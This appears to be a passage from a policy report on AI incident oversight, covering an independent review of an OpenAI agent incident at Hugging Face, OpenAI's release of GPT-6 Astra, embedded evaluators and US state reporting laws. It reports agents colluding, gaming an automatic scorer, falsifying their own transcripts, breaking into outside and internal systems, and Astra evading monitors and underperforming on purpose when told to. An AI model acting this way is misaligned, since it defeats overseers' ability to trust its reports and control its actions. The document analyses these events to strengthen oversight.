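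On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. Two came from METR, the external evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in enough detail to show how much the three could check.

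The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. At first they had about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning, commands and results, and a partial copy of the message board the agents had set up. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. The full copy arrived late on the last day of the visit. During the second visit the reviewers began to suspect that they were seeing only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and put the share at roughly 30%.

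For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether this set was complete, the reviewers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They believe they found the agent in 99 cases and located the exact action in 93. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

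The extra data changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed a different result from the one a command had produced. A report based on the first visit would have missed this, although the reviewers' first draft did warn that they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had.

Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. OpenAI also commented on three drafts, including on their emphasis and tone. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30.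 The private version contained more than 100, so the reviewers had to paraphrase the rest.

The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that, while drafting and editing, they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. Reviewers with a legal right of access would not face this pressure, because they would not need an invitation.

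The agreement limited the work to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers could not examine:

- the agents' earlier message boards, which went back to May
- the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
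- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate

With these exclusions, the independent review does not address whether the fixes work. A governing body would want to know that above all when deciding whether OpenAI may resume similar tests.

The reviewers also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often uncritically accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the model lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Checking samples by hand could partly protect them. Using another company's model for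 some of the work would have been a stronger check, if OpenAI had been willing to share its transcripts outside the company.

### How the findings compare with OpenAI's

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the independent report. The independent reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not set out to verify it, so agreement between the two is some evidence that they are accurate, though both are based on records that OpenAI supplied.

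Both reports attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents were this model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Both reports also trace the behaviour to faulty test questions. The test, called ExploitGym, asks a model to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness, but in some programs that weakness can't be used to break in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

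The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or at least 269, are impossible by the intended route. If they are right, models have produced correct answers to at least 71 tasks that have no legitimate solution. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from cheating.

The independent review found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found between three and six that briefly considered it, but none that did. This is one of the more important results for risk assessors, because a safety plan that relied on some agents reporting the others would have failed here.

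OpenAI's report includes the warnings from May to early July and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, both of which the independent reviewers had to leave out. The public knows about the missed alert of 27 June only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already knew how to produce the right answers but thought the scorer would check how they had got them. It did not, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. The independent account fits the details better, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. OpenAI's report also mentions attempts to trick the scorer, so this is partly a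 difference of emphasis. The motive still affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off public websites would help against agents looking for answers but not against agents trying to fool the scorer.

The disagreement about the logs is more serious. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set. The falsifications were all small, obvious experiments. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different copy of the logs, but the reviewers believed their transcripts were the kind a real grading model would have used. They also could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

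Neither document settles this, and a technical panel should ask about it first. If agents can alter the logs, a complete set of logs is no longer enough. The reviewers had a similar worry about the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

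### Obstacles to outside review

Developers do not always know what their agents have done. OpenAI contacted the victim of its own agents' attack as a concerned customer. It found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search old records. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, which had learned of some cases from the press, told ECO and other outlets that the problem was not confined to OpenAI and Anthropic.

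Even a developer that cooperates chooses what to release. OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood could examine and selected the early transcripts it gave them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds the agents that investigators already suspect but may miss others. The reviewers overcame this by asking for a simpler, broader search, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

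Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI updated its first account several times, partly to say that Astra, its next model, was not involved. OpenAI's technical report repeats that the agents in the attack ran on other models, but it also says that a separate model from the same family as Astra broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A panel reviewing Astra would want to know about that related model. Dubach accepts corrections as long as the company dates and explains them, which seems right, since the alternative is to say nothing until every detail is certain.

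Even a company willing to share evidence will withhold some of it to protect trade secrets and security. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the main model and how much computing each agent could use. Some of this would interest competitors, but the training is also the most likely explanation for the model's behaviour. Security reasons can be just as hard for outsiders to assess. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, a sensible precaution that also kept the reviewers from testing it.

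OpenAI's outside lawyers brought in experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help respond to the incident. In many countries a company can withhold work that experts do for its lawyers, so some of the best analysis of the incident may never reach a regulator.

Finally, outsiders cannot repeat the event. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days and influenced each other in ways nobody planned. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. The table compares that access with what the reviewers had in August.

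| Access METR considers necessary | Access in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A little over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

For the deepest investigations, METR would also like to retrain models with parts of the data removed to see which parts caused the behaviour. That would be expensive, and few companies are likely to volunteer. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The August review did that and was published 28 days after the agreement.

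Some readers thought the reviewers had settled for too little. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this for severe incidents. Such a law would remove the need to negotiate, but investigators would still have had doubtful logs and so much data that they needed something like GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts.

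### Reasons for waiting and withholding

OpenAI explained the Medicare delay by saying it wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has since admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

A short message in August, with the details to follow, would have let Services Australia close the portal about a month earlier. A complete account is useful, and a premature warning can send an agency looking for the wrong thing, but Services Australia needed very little detail. Its staff confirmed the weakness four days after they opened the five-paragraph email, with a weekend in between. By then the portal had stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the weakness, and anyone else might have found it in that time.

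Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Australia it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia could test that claim against its own logs, and its security team began to do so. Having these logs gives victims an advantage over other outsiders, but the advantage was limited in this case because the agency's systems had failed to detect the breach, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why they had missed it.

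On 3 August, METR and Redwood proposed reviewing a broader set of records and offered to go ahead without it if speed mattered more. OpenAI chose the faster option, saying that the full set would take substantial additional time to assemble. It delivered most of the set 12 days later. A delay of that length was a real drawback, but a modest one compared with publishing conclusions drawn from 30% of the activity.

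Victims of an incident can also want to control when it is disclosed. According to Information Age, the security chief of Services Australia wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The agency was still checking its logs and repairing the portal, so it had some reason to keep quiet. But if both the developer and the victim prefer not to disclose an incident, an outside panel may never hear about it unless one of them has a duty to report it.

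By then OpenAI had begun to promise to disclose incidents within fixed periods. A member of the minister's staff, citing news reports, wrote that the company would do so within six business days if an incident was ready for publication and within 12 if it needed a minor investigation. If the longer period had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI currently decides whether an incident is "ready", and the promise depends a good deal on who makes that decision.

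## GPT-6 Astra: review by a company's own safety committee

Most new evidence about an advanced AI model first reaches employees of the company that built it. They can test the model before anyone outside has heard of it, but they report to executives who want to sell it. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff found that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI followed a procedure it had written in April 2025 and began releasing the model 27 days after announcing the finding.

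### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with AI capabilities that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

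Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether more evidence is needed, for instance from experts who try to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more tests.

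The group is the technical panel, and the chief executive or a designee is the governing body. The chief executive appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members cannot delay a release by refusing to finish their work, because the framework lets the leadership decide without them. Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

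OpenAI has not set a time limit for any step, including the fast track for urgent risks. As written, the framework is cautious by default, since a model over a threshold stays unreleased until its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive decides when they are good enough, and the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

Outside review is optional. OpenAI uses external testers if it thinks a model warrants them and they are available, and the group "may opt" to hear independent experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and EU law, also leaves the choice to the company. Under the framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and it publishes material changes to the framework within 30 days. Neither period limits how long OpenAI may take to assess a new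 finding.

Accounts also differ on who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team, but the change came only days before the Astra review.

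### From the first warning to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

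| Date (2026) | Days since 7 August | Step | Evidence OpenAI had published | Outside bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical and pauses some work | No test results | OpenAI promises testing by government agencies and safety organisations, without naming them |
| 18 August | 11 | OpenAI describes its new controls, with much Astra work still on hold | Security and monitoring measures | None named |
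| 28 August | 21 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | Nothing new | None named |
| 1 September | 25 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Test scores and descriptions of successful attacks | Maintainers of software in which Astra found two new flaws |
| 3 September | 27 | Rollout begins | System card and a summary of the risks | External testers, unnamed in the summary |
| 28 September | 52 | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its results | The same as on 3 September | UK AI Security Institute |

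OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the first test results along with the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A model's training data may include such flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

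Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control.

Outsiders could check little of this before the release. The software's maintainers could confirm the two new flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to them, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the private tests. The framework's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have applied the definition cautiously.

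An outsider has little reason to distrust OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical, since that label makes more work for the company and delays its income. The same post's finding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" deserves more suspicion, because it allowed OpenAI to sell the model.

OpenAI supported it with two main kinds of test. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something forbidden, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards would have to catch the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets around them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

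Two days later, on release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

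That is a fair qualification, but OpenAI's monitors read the model's reasoning to catch unauthorised actions, so one of the safeguards behind the release had become less reliable. The result also somewhat weakens the evidence from the planted targets, because a model that can hide its intentions might recognise a trap and avoid it. OpenAI left the problem out of its post of 1 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also declined that day to say when the broadly available version would be released. Outside experts who wanted to object before the release had two days to do so, and OpenAI's post had not told them about the main weakness or the release date.

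The UK institute published its results 25 days after the rollout began. It may have told OpenAI its findings much earlier, but customers and other governments had to decide whether to use Astra without the published assessment.

In its posts from 7 August to 3 September, OpenAI did not disclose what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. Under the framework, employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model's capabilities. The public can read OpenAI's reasoning for the release but has no right to see the group's advice, so it cannot tell whether the chief executive followed that advice.

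### The rule for a Critical model

If a model has Critical cyber capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text describes safeguards in detail only for High models. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI seems to have released Astra without revising the framework. It had promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, but two weeks later it still used the 2025 definition to designate Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to set out its new practices.

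For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for successful attempts) on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest run until 28 August, but some Astra training and tests that met the new security rules continued.

OpenAI could reply that the rule did not apply until it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. The first claim is weak, because OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Under that practice, the rule applied from 7 August. The second claim is stronger, because the framework requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it, and the August posts contain many specific requirements.

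Even on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the company worked out the Critical standard while preparing the first model that had to meet it. Engineers may have to work this way with a new technology, but outsiders then can't easily tell whether OpenAI strengthened the safeguards to meet the standard or wrote the standard to fit the safeguards it could have ready by September.

OpenAI has since made some of its rules stricter. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before it is released to customers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work is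 safe enough. A central system called Control Room can stop such a task within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models stop until it recovers, a much stricter default than any in the 2025 framework.

The 2025 framework has the Safety Advisory Group review every release within its scope. In the November post, OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This may be loose drafting, but the new rules don't make clear whether the group still sees every case.

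### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's procedure resembles OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. Anthropic has gone further in showing its reasoning to an outsider. METR reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports in the year before October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An evaluator who reads a company's argument about a risk can look for bad assumptions or missing evidence, rather than having to guess what the company relied on from tests of the model alone.

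In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. The two companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic says signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording leaves companies a good deal of choice, because an auditor might check whether a company follows its own rules, while an evaluator might only test a model.

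Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. The sources for METR's terms at Anthropic are CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The main source for Apollo's terms at OpenAI is thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical blog post that quotes the agreements at length.

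| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Records | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
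| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not pre-approved |
| Publication | Without Anthropic's approval | Two reports |
| What the company may remove | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

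Both evaluators may explain how removals affect their reports. Anthropic does not offer every evaluator the terms it gives METR. Those at the lowest of its three levels, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

This difference matters when an employee knows something that isn't in the records. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to meet a deadline. At Anthropic, METR could follow this up and publish it, within the agreed limits. At OpenAI, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it by other means. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. That offers some protection, but the public might still not learn about the monitor.

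OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

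Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports both positions. OpenAI is right about the missing standards, but Altman had promised employee-level access without waiting for any. The more serious gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the question Astra raised.

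Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, which is that it relies on only six people. The company compares it to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

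A small team can review a large archive by sampling it, as the Hugging Face reviewers did, but sampling works better for common problems than for rare ones. If 1% of incident reports conceal a serious failure, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of missing all of them, and the team would need to read about 300 to cut that chance to 5%. A team of six could read 300 reports, but serious failures may be much rarer than 1%, so the team also needs employees who will tell it where to look.

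### Standards for independence

The EU's AI Office is developing a scoring system for external evaluators. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July. On 21 October it published a report on the meeting, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need to have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change, and does not create a binding standard.

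A score suits this field better than a pass or fail, because almost every experienced evaluator has some ties. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and the European Commission has also hired it to help build tools for judging the risks of advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. METR was also the first to propose responsible scaling policies, which it now helps to assess. These ties may bias it in different directions, and none of them shows that its findings are wrong. But they mean that governments and companies rely on the same few people, who could share blind spots.

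Anthropic has similar criteria, under which an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition is hard for embedded evaluators to meet, because they use the company's laptops and offices and could lose their access if the company ended the agreement. If the AI Office counts this as operational influence, the evaluators with the best access could score lower for independence than those who see very little.

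### Whether a company should judge its own evidence

The best argument for company review is speed. OpenAI announced the Astra finding and restricted work on the model within a day of its conclusion, while the EU's AI Office has two weeks just to decide what to do with an alert. OpenAI's staff also had access to the unreleased model without having to negotiate for it. A government that had to review every such finding first would probably have acted later and with less information.

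Access and expertise did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, however. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. That error may have had nothing to do with profit. People who work on a system every day can share an assumption that a newcomer would question.

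The main objection is that the person who decides on a release also has a commercial interest in it. OpenAI can point to decisions that went against that interest. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI made these decisions after a public attack, while regulators and the press were watching, so they are weaker evidence of what it would decide under the same procedure in a year without an attack or close scrutiny.

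The board's power to reverse a decision is a better safeguard, though the board depends heavily on what leadership and staff tell it. Any employee can report a breach of the framework. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

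Company review and outside review can be used together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public bodies that evaluate models before release. But Apollo's assessment will take four months, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. An evaluator who starts negotiating when the warning arrives will be too late to finish before release.

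If METR had already been working inside OpenAI in August, on the terms it now has at Anthropic, it could have read the evidence on safeguards and published any disagreement before 3 September. OpenAI could still have released Astra if METR had objected, but the objection would have been public. Giving an evaluator this access in advance is probably the most useful change a company can make without a new law, and it slows the company very little.

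It would not stop a company from rewriting its rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the framework and the chief executive decides, as with releases. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

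A company that edits its framework may change what a regulator can hold it to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks, notes that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that these harms did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole. That view is defensible, and a framework for a fast-changing technology has to change too. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, covers manipulation again, although the company still calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

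## Reporting to US states: California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. But three states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to officials. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

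The laws are much more detailed about what a company must send than about what officials must do with it. In California, a large company can be penalized for failing to report an incident, but officials have no deadline for reading the reports they receive.

### What counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The developer of such a model must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

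- Someone gets at the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

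A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

A company therefore has nothing to report until someone has suffered harm, except in cases of deception. Late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

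The definition would not cover the hypothetical hospital agent that switches off its own activity log, because the log belongs to the hospital and the deception category covers only a model that deceives its developer. A researcher who noticed the behaviour could still report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public but may ignore them.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the office. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to attach logs.

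### Internal use, secrecy and whistleblowers

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

These summaries could be valuable, since the most capable systems are often the ones that customers cannot yet use. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company which must report only the assessments it makes has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring the published framework to describe how the company assesses internal use, although the company still decides how demanding that description is.

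California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. The provision allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need may read. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security.

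SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

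However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The late amendments removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that the changes left too few people eligible. A sales engineer who reports a breach of SB 53 can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but she may have no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

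### New York and Illinois

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Accounts of the law differ on when the 72 hours begin. Government Technology counts them from the discovery of an incident, while Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, and the law firm Fisher Phillips count them from the company's determination that an incident has occurred. The second reading gives a company more time, since it can investigate for weeks before making that determination.

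In Illinois, companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP (2026). The agency also receives summaries of risks from internal use. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, so officials in states with shorter deadlines learn of the same few events sooner.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins say California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The audit must include checking whether the company follows its own safety framework. None of OpenAI's four voluntary assessments covers this.

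### After the report arrives

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Company's time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Standing expert panel to assess reports | None | Apparently none, though the new office assesses large developers | Apparently none, though auditors check compliance |
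| State's time limit to respond | None | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Power to restrict a model because of a report | None in SB 53 | Apparently none | Apparently none |

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but it does not describe what a review involves, require anyone with AI expertise to take part or set a deadline. In the EU, by comparison, the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about a complete qualified alert.

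New York comes closest to having a technical reviewer. Its new office will assess large developers and publish a report every year, according to Government Technology. But the office is part of a regulator, and assessing a company yearly is different from judging a new incident within days.

The states' main sanction is a fine, which only the attorney general can seek. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can receive one. In Illinois the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A company can also be liable for breaking its own framework. If that framework forbids releasing a model without certain safeguards, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the release, but California's SB 53 gives no official the power to stop it. Another state law might, since SB 53 leaves those in place.

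California's yearly duties under SB 53 mainly serve to inform the legislature. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it is not required to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident.

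### California's new rules for auditors

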